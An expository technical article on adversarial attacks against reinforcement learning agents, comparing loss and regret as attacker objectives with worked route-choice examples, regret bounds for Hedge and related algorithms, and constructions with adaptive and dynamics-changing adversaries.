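# Regret and loss as adversary objectives in attacks on reinforcement learning

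## What loss and regret measure when an agent is attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward or penalty for each. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and StarCraft II, drive cars and steer robots. An adversarial attack is deliberate interference with an agent's observations, actions or rewards, usually to make it perform badly.

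Comparing attacks, or defending against the worst of them, requires a measure of how bad an attack is. Two common measures are loss and regret. An agent's loss is the total cost it incurs. Its regret is that loss minus the loss of a comparator, which is another policy, run in a specified world, that the analyst takes as the standard for what the agent could have done. Loss and regret often rank attacks the same way, but the most damaging attack by loss can be harmless by regret.

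### The agent and the ways to attack it

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which an agent uses a policy, or rule, to choose an action based on its internal state. The environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition kernel that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP.

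The rewards of one run add up to its return,

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, shrinks later rewards. The value of a policy $\pi$, written $V^\pi(s)$, is the return it earns on average from state $s$. An optimal policy is one with the highest value. In an episodic problem a run, or episode, ends after a set number of steps and the agent starts afresh, perhaps in an environment that has changed in the meantime. Theoretical papers tend to write losses in place of rewards. Only the sign changes: a low return is a high loss.

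An attacker can interfere with the loop between agent and environment at several points. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four exchanges, in which the attacker can change the environment's actual state, the observation the agent receives, the action before it reaches the environment, or the reward before it reaches the agent. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, instead lists five targets, namely the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. It also distinguishes between attacks during training, which poison the data the agent learns from, and attacks after deployment, which feed misleading inputs to a finished policy.

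*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two styles of attack on the dynamics (the transition kernel). The adversary either interferes at every step or sets a few environment parameters once, typically at the start of an episode, and keeps them fixed until it ends. In both styles, and on every channel, the attacker normally works under limits. McMahan and colleagues restrict it to a set of feasible manipulations, because some changes are physically impossible and others would reveal the attack. Other papers assign a penalty to each change and cap the total.

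When comparing loss with regret, the most important distinction among these channels is whether an attack changes the world or only what this particular agent believes. An attack that changes the world, such as blocking a road, changes how any policy would have fared, whereas a false traffic report changes only the agent's beliefs. An action attack can count as either kind, depending on whether the analyst assumes that the attacker would have tampered with the comparator's actions too.

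### Definitions

Suppose an agent makes choices $x_1, \dots, x_T$ over $T$ rounds, and that $\ell_t$ is the loss function in round $t$. The agent's loss is $\sum_t \ell_t(x_t)$. For a comparator that makes the same choice $u$ in every round, Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines regret as

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

Moving one term across gives the identity on which everything else here rests:

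$$\text{agent's loss} = \text{comparator's loss} + \text{regret}.$$

An attacker can raise the agent's loss by making the environment worse for both the agent and the comparator, or by widening the gap between their losses. An attacker that maximises loss gains equally from either, but one that maximises regret gains only from widening the gap.

"Regret" without further qualification means regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, which is the single choice that would have given the lowest total loss over the whole run. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines it in payoffs, as the total payoff of the best fixed action minus that of the algorithm, divided by the number of rounds. An algorithm is a no-regret learner if this average tends to zero on every possible sequence of payoffs. Its total regret may still grow, but more slowly than the number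 of rounds. Regret can also be negative, because an agent that switches choices at the right moments can beat every fixed choice.

In an MDP the choice in each round is a whole policy. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study an adversary that picks new losses and a new transition kernel for every episode. They write $V_t(\pi)$ for the expected loss of policy $\pi$ in episode $t$ (a value in costs, so lower is better), and define regret as

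$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_t(\pi_t) - V_t(\pi)\big)\right].$$

The subscript on $V_t$ appears in both terms, so the comparator is evaluated in the same attacked episodes as the agent. If the second term were instead the value of $\pi$ in an unattacked environment, the formula would look almost the same but could rank attacks quite differently. A comparator therefore has to be specified as both a policy and the environment in which it is evaluated.

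### Two attacks on a hundred trips

Suppose an agent makes the same trip 100 times and chooses between two routes each time. Route A has a loss of 0.2 per trip and route B has a loss of 0.5. Without an attack, the agent always takes route A, and its total loss is 20.

In the congestion attack, the attacker blocks both roads so that each trip incurs a loss of 0.9 on either route. The agent's total loss is 90. The best fixed route in hindsight would also have had a total loss of 90, so the agent's regret is 0.

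In the misdirection attack, the attacker leaves the roads unchanged but gives the agent false reports, and the agent takes Route B every time. Its loss is 50. Route A was open throughout and would have given a loss of 20, so the regret is 30.

| | No attack | Congestion | Misdirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's loss | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| Loss of the best fixed route, on the roads as they were | 20 | 90 | 20 |
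| Regret against that route | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Regret against the unattacked optimum (20) | 0 | 70 | 30 |

Congestion causes much more loss than misdirection, but only misdirection causes regret against the best route in hindsight. The last row also measures regret, but against route A on untouched roads, which has a loss of 20 whatever the attacker does. Congestion then scores 70 and misdirection 30, the same order as for loss. So readers learn very little from a claim that an attack "maximises regret" unless they know the comparator.

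The two objectives can lead to different attacks when an attacker can both raise costs, to at most 1 a trip, and send false reports. Any plan that makes the agent incur a cost of 1 on every trip maximises loss. Raising both routes to 1 does this, with a loss of 100 and a regret of 0. To maximise regret, the attacker must also leave a good route available and keep the agent from taking it. Its best plan is to raise only B to 1, leave A at 0.2 and use false reports to lure the agent onto B, for a loss of 100 and a regret of 80.

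### When the two objectives pick the same attack

A short calculation settles when the choice of objective matters to an attacker. Fix the victim's policy. Let $\nu$ stand for an attack from the feasible set, $L(\nu)$ for the victim's loss under it and $c(\nu)$ for the comparator's loss. Regret is $R(\nu) = L(\nu) - c(\nu)$, so for any two attacks

$$R(\nu_1) - R(\nu_2) = \big[L(\nu_1) - L(\nu_2)\big] - \big[c(\nu_1) - c(\nu_2)\big].$$

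If the comparator's loss does not depend on the attack, the second bracket is zero. Regret and loss then rank all attacks in the same order, so the attack that maximises one maximises the other. This still holds under a budget, which only removes attacks from the feasible set. It also holds with a penalty for each manipulation, because the attacker subtracts the same penalty from either score. The victim can even learn during the attack, provided its learning algorithm is fixed.

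By the same equation, regret and loss rank two attacks in opposite orders only if switching from one to the other raises the comparator's loss by more than it raises the agent's. Switching from misdirection to congestion raises the agent's loss by 40 and the loss of the best route in hindsight by 70, so regret falls by 30.

If the comparator is fixed, the attack that minimises the victim's expected reward also maximises its regret, so the attacker can find it without computing the comparator. McMahan and colleagues show that, for a fixed victim policy, finding this attack amounts to solving an MDP in which the attacker is the agent. The attacker can do this in polynomial time with standard planning methods.

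Orabona's historical notes trace regret to Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by his fellow statistician Abraham Wald. Wald had proposed choosing the action with the best worst-case utility, assuming that the best action in every state of the world has utility 0. The comparator is then constant, so minimising the worst regret is the same as minimising the worst loss. Savage dropped this assumption and subtracted the utility of the best action in each state. He called the resulting difference "loss", which can confuse readers of the older literature. He disliked the word "regret", which seems to come from John Milnor.

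The equivalence fails under congestion, where the attack itself changes the loss the comparator would have had. It also fails when a defender is choosing the policy and the comparator depends on that choice. For example, some papers use "regret" for the performance drop, which is a policy's value without the attack minus its value under attack. For a fixed policy, the unattacked value is a constant, so the equivalence holds. When a defender compares policies, the unattacked value changes with the policy. Suppose the defender can keep the policy that takes A and can be misdirected, with a total loss of 20 unattacked and 50 attacked, or switch to one that ignores all reports and always takes a third route with a loss of 0.6, for a total of 60 either way. The second policy has no performance drop, but its loss is higher with or without the attack.

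A defender's choice also changes when the comparator varies with the adversary's move, because subtracting the comparator changes which move is worst for each policy. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) trained agents for a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The possible partners included one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies the agent's last move. The adversary chose how often the agent met each partner. An agent trained for the highest worst-case utility scored at least 3.00 points with every partner but fell as much as 9.00 points short of the best achievable score. An agent trained for the lowest worst-case regret secured only 2.26 points, but its largest shortfall was 3.79. The utility-trained agent had mostly learned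 to defect, because the partner that always defects was its worst case, and it had learned little about how to play with a cooperative partner.

### The comparators in use

The literature on attacks uses the word "regret" with at least eight different comparators.

- The best fixed policy in hindsight is the default in online learning. An attack changes this comparator whenever it changes the losses or dynamics that enter the sum. Where the attacker falsifies only the reported losses, analysts can compute regret on the true losses (clean regret) or on the altered ones (corrupted regret).
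- The best sequence of policies, free to change from round to round, gives dynamic regret. Wang and colleagues caution that bounds on it are generally not comparable with bounds against a fixed policy.
- The agent's own record, with each action swapped throughout for its best substitute, gives swap regret. Hartline treats it as the second standard notion alongside best-in-hindsight regret.
- A fixed policy, scored as if the adversary had responded to it from the start, gives policy regret, which comes from *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012).
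- The optimal policy for the true dynamics is the comparator of Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Their attacker corrupts what the agent learns in training and never touches the true dynamics, so this comparator stays put.
- The optimal policy for whichever environment the adversary picked moves with every pick. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use it for training levels such as maze layouts.
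- The same policy without the attack gives the performance drop. Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, call this regret, as did Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, under the name "adversarial regret".
- A target policy that the attacker wants the agent to adopt serves as the standard in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), where the attacker's success depends on how rarely the agent departs from it.

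### Reasons for choosing one or the other

The case for using loss is that it measures the harm the victim suffers. A car crash hurts a passenger just as much if every other driving policy would also have crashed. Villin and colleagues recommend worst-case utility when performance must never fall below some floor, and give casualties in surgery as the example. Loss also takes far less computation. Regret requires knowing how well the comparator would have done, which in their setting meant finding a best response to every scenario. For a cooking game with partners, they could only estimate those best responses, by training a separate policy for 10 million steps per scenario.

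One reason to measure regret rather than loss is that some loss is unavoidable. In Orabona's example, an opponent draws numbers at random, and the player guesses each one and incurs the squared error as loss. Even a player who knew the distribution and always guessed its mean would incur a loss equal to the variance, on average, in each round. Subtracting the variance leaves the part of the average loss that depends on how well the player guesses. Total loss is even less informative when the opponent is hostile. *Online learning of a panoply of quantum objects* (2024) notes that an adversary who can respond to the learner can mark every prediction wrong, which makes the number of wrong predictions a poor measure of how good the learner is.

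A similar problem arises when the adversary is used to train the agent. An adversary that minimises the agent's return may choose tasks that no policy could solve, from which the agent learns nothing. Such tasks have zero regret for every policy, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to choose them. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that, when success and failure are clearly enough separated, a policy with the lowest worst-case regret succeeds whenever some policy can guarantee success. Maximising worst-case return does not guarantee this.

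A learner can also bound its regret in advance. On the hundred trips, no learner can guarantee a loss below 100 if the attacker may set the loss on both routes to 1. A learner that picks its route by a deterministic rule cannot guarantee low regret either. As in Hartline's proof, the attacker predicts the learner's next route and assigns a loss of 1 to that route and 0 to the other. The learner's total loss is 100. It took one of the two routes on at most 50 trips, and taking that route every time would have given a loss of at most 50, so its regret is at least 50.

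A learner can limit its regret by randomising. Hartline analyses exponential weights, an algorithm that chooses each action with a probability that grows with its past payoff. For $k$ actions, $n$ rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected total regret is at most $2\sqrt{n \ln k}$, or about 17 for two routes and 100 trips. This bound holds for any sequence of costs the attacker fixes in advance, as long as the learner hears the true cost of both routes after each trip. The misdirection attack produced a regret of 30. To reach that on average against this learner, an attacker who sets the costs would also have to falsify the reports.

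## An adversary that sets losses and dynamics in advance

The simplest adversary to analyse plans its whole attack before the agent acts. It may know the agent's learning algorithm in full, but not the outcomes of the algorithm's random draws. Unlike an opponent that reacts to the agent, it cannot change its plan during play. In the example with two routes and a hundred trips, the plan is a table of 200 losses.

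A loss-maximising attacker sets every loss to 1, which requires no knowledge of the agent. As before, the agent then suffers the largest possible loss, $T$ over $T$ rounds, but has zero regret.

A regret-maximising attacker has a harder job, because a learner that randomises well can keep its regret small against every possible table.

### The Hedge algorithm

The standard learner for this problem is Hedge, which is the exponential-weights algorithm that Hartline analyses, written for losses. In each round it chooses among $N$ options, and afterwards it sees what all of them cost. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, writes the weight of option $i$ in round $t$ as

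$$w_{t,i} = \exp\Big(-\eta_t \sum_{j=1}^{t-1} \ell_{j,i}\Big),$$

where $\ell_{j,i}$ is the option's cost in round $j$ and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how strongly past costs count. Hedge picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. With $\eta_t = \sqrt{8 \log N / t}$ (logarithms here are natural), its expected loss exceeds that of any fixed option by at most

$$\sqrt{2T \log N} + \frac{\log N}{8}.$$

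For two options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 118. The attacker can still make the agent lose 10,000.

The proof is short if the learning rate is a constant $\eta$. Let $\hat L$ be Hedge's total expected loss and $L^*$ the best option's total loss. The weights start with a sum of $N$, and they end with a sum of at least $e^{-\eta L^*}$, since the best option alone contributes that much. In each round the sum shrinks by a factor that depends on Hedge's own expected loss in that round, $\hat\ell_t$. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, the factor is at most $e^{-\eta \hat\ell_t + \eta^2/8}$. Multiplying the factors together and taking logarithms gives

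$$\hat L - L^* \le \frac{\log N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same argument with a slightly cruder inequality. The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \log N / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T/2)\log N}$, the form of the bound in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022). For two options and 10,000 rounds, this is 59. The other figure, 118, is larger because $T$ is not known beforehand.

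Hedge is protected by how slowly it shifts probability between options. At the best constant learning rate for 10,000 rounds, it still picks an option about 9% of the time when that option's cumulative loss is 100 higher than the other's. So if an attacker makes one route look good for a long stretch and then spoils it, Hedge will still have some probability on the other route.

The regret bound also limits total loss, but only if something else limits the comparator's loss. If the attacker cannot raise route A's loss above 0.2 per trip, Hedge loses at most 2,000 + 118 = 2,118 over 10,000 trips, whatever the attacker does to route B.

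### Nearly equal options

To cause regret, the attacker has to make one option better than the rest. The learner soon finds the better option if the gap is wide, and picking the wrong one adds almost no regret if the gap is tiny. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyzes this tradeoff for a learner that sees only the outcome of the option it picks, when each option has a fixed average. A good learner needs roughly $(\log T)/\Delta^2$ tries to reject an option that is worse by $\Delta$, so over $T$ rounds that option causes regret of order $(\log T)/\Delta$, and never more than $\Delta T$. These two limits meet at a gap of about $\sqrt{(\log T)/T}$, or 0.03 for 10,000 rounds.

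When the learner sees every loss, the attacker can set the losses with coin flips. Before play, it flips a fair coin for each of the $T$ rounds. Heads gives route A a loss of 1 and route B a loss of 0, and tails does the reverse. Past flips don't help predict the next one, so every learner has an expected loss of $T/2$. But the flips rarely split evenly. Over 10,000 rounds, the better route's total loss is on average about 40 below 5,000, so the learner's expected regret is about 40, or about $\sqrt{T/(2\pi)}$ in general. Since this is an average over all possible tables of flips, at least one table causes at least that much regret, and an attacker who knows the algorithm can choose that table in advance.

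So every learner has a worst-case regret of at least 40 here, and a tuned Hedge's is at most 59. When separate coin flips set the losses of each of $N$ options, the best option beats the average by an amount of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) credits Francesco Orabona and Dávid Pál with a lower bound of this order that holds for finite $T$. Hedge's rate is therefore the best possible, as *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) also notes.

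The coin attack inflicts only half the loss of the all-ones table, and that is no accident. Ito quotes a bound for a version of Hedge that adapts its learning rate to the costs it has seen. Up to constants, its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L^*(T-L^*)}{T} \log N}.$$

This bound is largest when the best option's total loss is $T/2$. If the attacker raises that loss to $0.99T$, the bound falls to a fifth of its peak. An attacker who pushes this learner's loss close to the maximum must therefore give up most of the regret they could have caused.

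An attacker can force more regret by hiding the losses of the options the learner did not take. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sketches a construction in which each of $N$ options gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability $1/2 + \sqrt{N/T}$. Over $T$ rounds, the learner must try some option no more than $T/N$ times. An average over $T/N$ coin flips has a random error of about $\sqrt{N/T}$, which is as large as the gap, so the learner cannot tell whether it has neglected the good option. The regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}$, and for any learner, some environment forces at least $\sqrt{NT}/24$. The change from $\log N$ to $N$ hardly matters for two routes, but with a million options it raises the rate about 270-fold, and a decision process with several steps has far more than a million policies.

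### Episodes with fixed dynamics

Suppose now that the agent faces $T$ episodes of $K$ steps each. The attacker picks a new loss function for every episode but cannot change the dynamics. The agent does not know the dynamics and sees only the losses of the state-action pairs it visits.

Regret still grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) cites an algorithm whose regret is at most of order $K S\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the total number of states across all steps and $A$ is the number of actions. The bound grows linearly with $S$, even though the number of policies grows exponentially.

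This is because under fixed dynamics each policy visits each state-action pair with a fixed probability. The policy's expected loss in an episode is the sum, over all pairs, of this probability times the pair's loss in that episode. The attacker can change the losses but not the probabilities, and the learner can estimate the probabilities from all past episodes.

### A lock whose dynamics change

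If the attacker can also change the dynamics, data from past episodes may give the learner no information about the next one. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds an attack of this kind from a combination lock with a fixed secret code of $K$ binary digits. At each step the agent is in one of two states, labelled 0 and 1. One state is live and the other is dead, and the attacker redraws which is live for every step of every episode. In a live state, the correct action depends on the state's label and the secret digit for that step, and it leads to the next live state. The wrong action leads to a dead state, from which no action leads back to a live one.

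The agent sees the labels but not which states are live. Whatever it does, the labels look like coin flips, so the transitions teach it nothing. Only the reward at the end carries information, because it is somewhat more likely after a live path. Learning the code is then as hard as finding the best of $2^K$ options when the learner sees only the outcome of the one it tries. Tian and colleagues prove that any learner's worst-case regret is at least of order

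$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^K T},\; T\big\}.$$

With 20 binary digits there are about a million codes. Suppose the right code earns 1/4 more per episode than any other. In 100,000 episodes a learner can try at most a tenth of the codes, so its expected regret is more than 20,000 out of a possible 25,000. Regret is this high because the attacker has made one fixed policy the best in every episode, but the learner is unlikely to find it in that time.

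The adversary does most of its damage by hiding the dynamics from the learner. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) studies a learner that sees each episode's transition kernel and loss function after the episode ends. Such a learner could compute the loss every policy would have incurred and run Hedge with one weight per policy. With ten steps, five states at each step and four actions, there are $4^{50}$ deterministic Markov policies, which choose an action from the current state and step alone, but Hedge's bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about 69. Since the loss in an episode can reach 10, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most about $59\sqrt{T}$.

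No computer can store $4^{50}$ weights, though, and a shortcut is unlikely. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) reports an earlier proof that no-regret learning against arbitrary dynamics is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem whose difficulty some cryptography relies on. The paper also studies games in which an opponent's moves determine the dynamics. If the opponent reveals its policy after every episode, regret against the best Markov policy is of order $\sqrt{T}$. If the learner sees only the opponent's moves, regret can be exponential in $K$, even when the opponent just draws one of $K$ fixed policies at random for each episode.

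### Paying for the amount of change

Jin and colleagues looked for a guarantee between these extremes, one that gets worse as the dynamics change more. They measure the change by

$$C^P = \min_{P'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \max_{s,a} \big\| P_t(\cdot \mid s,a) - P'(\cdot \mid s,a) \big\|_1,$$

where $P_t$ is the kernel in episode $t$, $P'$ is the single kernel that fits the whole sequence best, and the maximum runs over the states and actions at step $k$. If the dynamics never change, $C^P$ is 0. It can be as large as $2KT$. Their algorithm estimates a single kernel from its observations, widens its margin of error to allow for $C^P$, and has regret of order $\sqrt{T} + C^P$, however the attacker sets the losses. The algorithm need not know $C^P$. A second layer runs copies with different guesses and learns which to trust.

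This is a strong guarantee when the dynamics barely change, but $C^P$ grows quickly. Suppose the attacker alters a single junction, so that one turn leads to the motorway in odd episodes and to a dead end in even ones. The best-fitting kernel gives each destination probability 1/2 and is off by 1 in every episode, so $C^P = T$ and the bound is no better than the trivial one. Jin and colleagues' theorem also multiplies $C^P$ by $K S^4 A$, so with 15 states and four actions the bound beats the trivial one only if $C^P$ is below about $T/200{,}000$. These are upper limits, and the real regret may be far lower.

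### Why the comparator needs a memory

Wang and colleagues dropped $C^P$ and asked what a learner can achieve when the dynamics are completely arbitrary. They first had to change the comparator, which for Jin and colleagues is the best Markov policy. Under fixed dynamics, some Markov policy is optimal for the average of the attacker's loss functions, so a history-dependent policy would not be a stronger comparator. But if the dynamics change between episodes, the early steps of an episode can reveal which kernel is in force, and a policy that remembers those steps can outperform every Markov policy.

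Their example alternates two kernels over five episodes, starting with the first. The best last action depends on the kernel, but the agent takes that action from the same state under both. A Markov policy has to choose one action there. Its best choice is the action that suits the kernel used in three of the episodes, which gives an average loss of 2/5. The state one step earlier differs between the kernels, so a policy that remembers it always chooses correctly and has a loss of 0.

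An agent that matches the best Markov policy has a total loss of 4,000 across 10,000 such episodes. For the same attack and the same loss, its regret is 0 by Jin and colleagues' definition and 4,000 by Wang and colleagues'.

A stronger comparator makes low regret harder to achieve, but it does not cause the exponential regret in the combination lock, since the policy that opens the lock is Markov.

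### Learning without a model of the dynamics

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, Adversarial Dynamics Follow-the-Regularized-Leader (AD-FTRL), never estimates the dynamics. An estimate of the average kernel would be misleading, because a policy's average result over many kernels generally differs from its result under the average kernel. In the example above, averaging the two kernels would erase the link between the earlier state and the right last action. This mismatch produces the $C^P$ term in earlier bounds.

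AD-FTRL works with whole trajectories. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability is the product of two terms: $\Pi_\pi(\tau)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ picks those actions when it meets those states, and $F_t(\tau)$, the probability that the attacker's kernel produces those states in response to the actions. A policy's expected loss in episode $t$ is therefore

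$$V_t(\pi) = \sum_\tau \Pi_\pi(\tau)\, F_t(\tau)\, \ell_t(\tau),$$

where $\ell_t(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total loss. The learner controls only $\Pi_\pi$. Everything the attacker controls collapses into one number per trajectory, $F_t(\tau)\,\ell_t(\tau)$, and the learner can estimate that number without knowing either part of it.

In each episode the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It runs its current policy and records the trajectory and its loss.
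2. It divides the loss by the probability with which the policy chose those actions, plus a small constant that keeps the result from exploding. If the policy chose each of three actions with probability 1/4, this multiplies the loss by almost 64. Every other trajectory gets an estimate of 0 for the episode.
3. It adds the estimate to a running total for each trajectory.
4. It picks the policy that minimises the estimated past loss plus an entropy penalty, which discourages abrupt commitments. Every action keeps a small probability, typically $1/T$.

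Dividing by the policy's probability makes up for the trajectories that the learner rarely tries. Apart from the small constant, the estimates are correct on average under any sequence of kernels. They are also very noisy, and the noise grows with the number of trajectories. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions at each step, there are about $(|S||A|)^K$ of them, and the regret is at most of order

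$$\sqrt{(|S||A|)^K\, T},$$

ignoring logarithms and factors of $K$.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. In their hard example, the attacker fixes a secret policy that depends on history. For each episode, it draws a random sequence of states and builds a kernel that leads the agent along that sequence while it takes the secret policy's actions, and sends it to a random state if it takes a wrong one. As with the combination lock, every trajectory looks equally likely whatever the agent does, and only a slightly lower chance of a bad ending distinguishes the secret policy. For a problem with two states and two actions per step, the exponential factor rises from Tian and colleagues' $2^K$ to $4^K$.

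Sublinear regret is therefore possible against arbitrary dynamics, but it can take a very long time to appear. With five states, four actions and three steps, there are 8,000 trajectories, and the bound falls below $T$ only after about 8,000 episodes, ignoring constants. With five steps it takes 3.2 million episodes, and with ten it takes about $10^{13}$, or more than 300 years at 1,000 episodes a second.

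Even in the smallest case, the constants leave a wide gap between the bounds. At a million episodes, the lower bound guarantees the attacker a regret of only about 700, while the upper bound is about 89,000 before logarithmic factors. Computation is also an obstacle because step 4 optimises over all the trajectories. Wang and colleagues describe a variant that updates only the histories the agent has just visited, so the computation per episode no longer grows exponentially with $K$. They concede that AD-FTRL may be of limited use when data are scarce.

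### What each attacker can guarantee

| What the attacker sets in advance | Largest loss it can force | Largest regret it can force on the best learner |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of $N$ options, all revealed afterwards | $T$ | order $\sqrt{T \log N}$ |
| Costs of $N$ options, only the chosen one revealed | $T$ | order $\sqrt{NT}$ |
| Losses in $K$-step episodes, dynamics fixed | $KT$ | order $\sqrt{T}$, times a polynomial in $K$ and the numbers of states and actions |
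| Losses and hidden dynamics in $K$-step episodes | $KT$ | order $\min\{T, \sqrt{(\lvert S\rvert \lvert A\rvert)^K T}\}$ |

An attacker that wants to increase the agent's loss benefits from controlling the dynamics only if it can't control the losses. In that case, if there is a high-loss state at every step, it can send the agent there whatever the agent does, again with no regret. An attacker that wants regret benefits when the dynamics are hidden from the agent, because average regret can then persist for longer than anyone will run the system, rather than soon fading.

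A defender facing an attacker that maximises loss has to restrict what the attacker can set. If the attacker maximises regret, the defender can randomise and try to observe the dynamics after each episode. Shorter episodes help a great deal because $K$ is an exponent.

A defender can also use a weaker comparator. When the attacker is an opponent in a fixed game, Tian and colleagues compare the learner with the game's minimax value, the most a player can secure on average against a perfect opponent. Their algorithm keeps regret against this value to order $T^{2/3}$, even if it never sees the opponent's moves. For a given starting position, the minimax value does not depend on the attack, so maximizing loss and maximizing regret again lead to the same attack.

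The weaker standard does not count missed opportunities. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. Over 1,000 games, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average. This is the minimax value, so the player has no regret by this measure. A player who always chose paper would have won 500 games and drawn the rest.

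## An opponent that reacts to the agent's behaviour

Regret compares the agent's total loss with the loss the best fixed policy in hindsight would have had under the same loss functions. This is reasonable if the adversary chose the loss functions in advance, since the fixed policy would have faced the same ones. An adversary that reacts to the agent's behaviour might have chosen quite different loss functions against the fixed policy.

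Suppose that whenever the agent takes route B, the attacker blocks both roads on the next trip, so that either route costs 1. After the agent takes route A, the attacker leaves both roads clear. An agent that takes B on all hundred trips loses 99.5. With the same blockages, taking A every time would have cost 99.2, so the agent's hindsight regret is only 0.3. But if the agent had actually taken A every time, the attacker would never have blocked either road, and the loss would have been 20. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* points out that a learner could keep its regret low this way, by provoking the adversary until every alternative looks as bad as its own choice.

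### The first-action attack

An attacker can exploit this gap against any learner. It secretly picks one of the two routes at random as the good one. On the first trip, the good route has a loss of 0 and the other has a loss of 1. From the second trip on, both routes have a loss of 0 if the agent took the good route on the first trip, and a loss of 1 if it did not.

If the agent starts on the wrong route, its loss over $T$ trips is $T$. Switching routes later would not have helped, so the best fixed route in hindsight has a loss of $T-1$ and the regret is 1. But an agent that had taken the good route from the start would have lost nothing, so the wrong first choice added $T$ to the loss. The agent makes that choice half the time, so its expected loss is $T/2$, or 50 over a hundred trips. No learner can do better, because only the first choice matters and the learner makes it before it has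 any information. With $N$ routes, only one of them good, the expected loss rises to $T(1-1/N)$.

Policy regret counts this cost. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$ when the agent has made the choices $x_1,\dots,x_t$. If $X_1,\dots,X_T$ are the agent's actual choices, its policy regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

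Hindsight regret would use $f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)$ in the second sum, which combines the agent's earlier choices with the comparator's current choice. The two definitions agree when losses do not depend on earlier choices. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a more demanding comparator, the best sequence of strategies that may respond to the history of play.

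For a given reaction rule, the second sum, which is the comparator's loss, is constant, so an agent that minimises policy regret also minimises its own loss and gains nothing by provoking the adversary. However, the adversary chooses the rule, so it can still change the comparator. To cause policy regret, the adversary must leave a good fixed policy available, as with hindsight regret.

The first-action attack works because the attacker keeps responding to the learner's first choice for the rest of the game. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends the attack to games with many steps. The opponent looks only at the learner's policy in the first episode. If that was the policy the learner was most likely to start with, the opponent plays harshly in every later episode. The learner's hindsight regret is zero, but its policy regret grows linearly.

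An attacker with a long memory can also exploit an algorithm's caution. EXP3 is a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the loss of their own choice (bandit feedback). Suppose the attacker runs a copy of EXP3 on the agent's past choices and sets each route's loss to the probability that the copy gives that route. As *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* notes, the probabilities converge to equal shares, so with two routes EXP3 loses about $T/2$. An agent that stuck to one route would have lost far less, because the copy's probability for that route would have fallen.

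### Mini-batching against a short memory

An agent can do better if the attacker's memory is bounded, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on the agent's current action and its previous $m$ actions. The agent can then use mini-batching, which divides the run into blocks of $\tau$ rounds. An ordinary learning algorithm picks one action per block, the agent repeats that action throughout the block, and the algorithm receives only the block's average loss.

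The first $m$ losses in a block may still reflect the previous block's action. After that, the attacker remembers only the current action and responds as if the agent had always taken it. So each block gives a nearly correct measurement of what a fixed policy would have cost. If the original algorithm has hindsight regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, and $\tau$ is larger than $m$, the policy regret is at most

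$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{mT}{\tau} + \tau.$$
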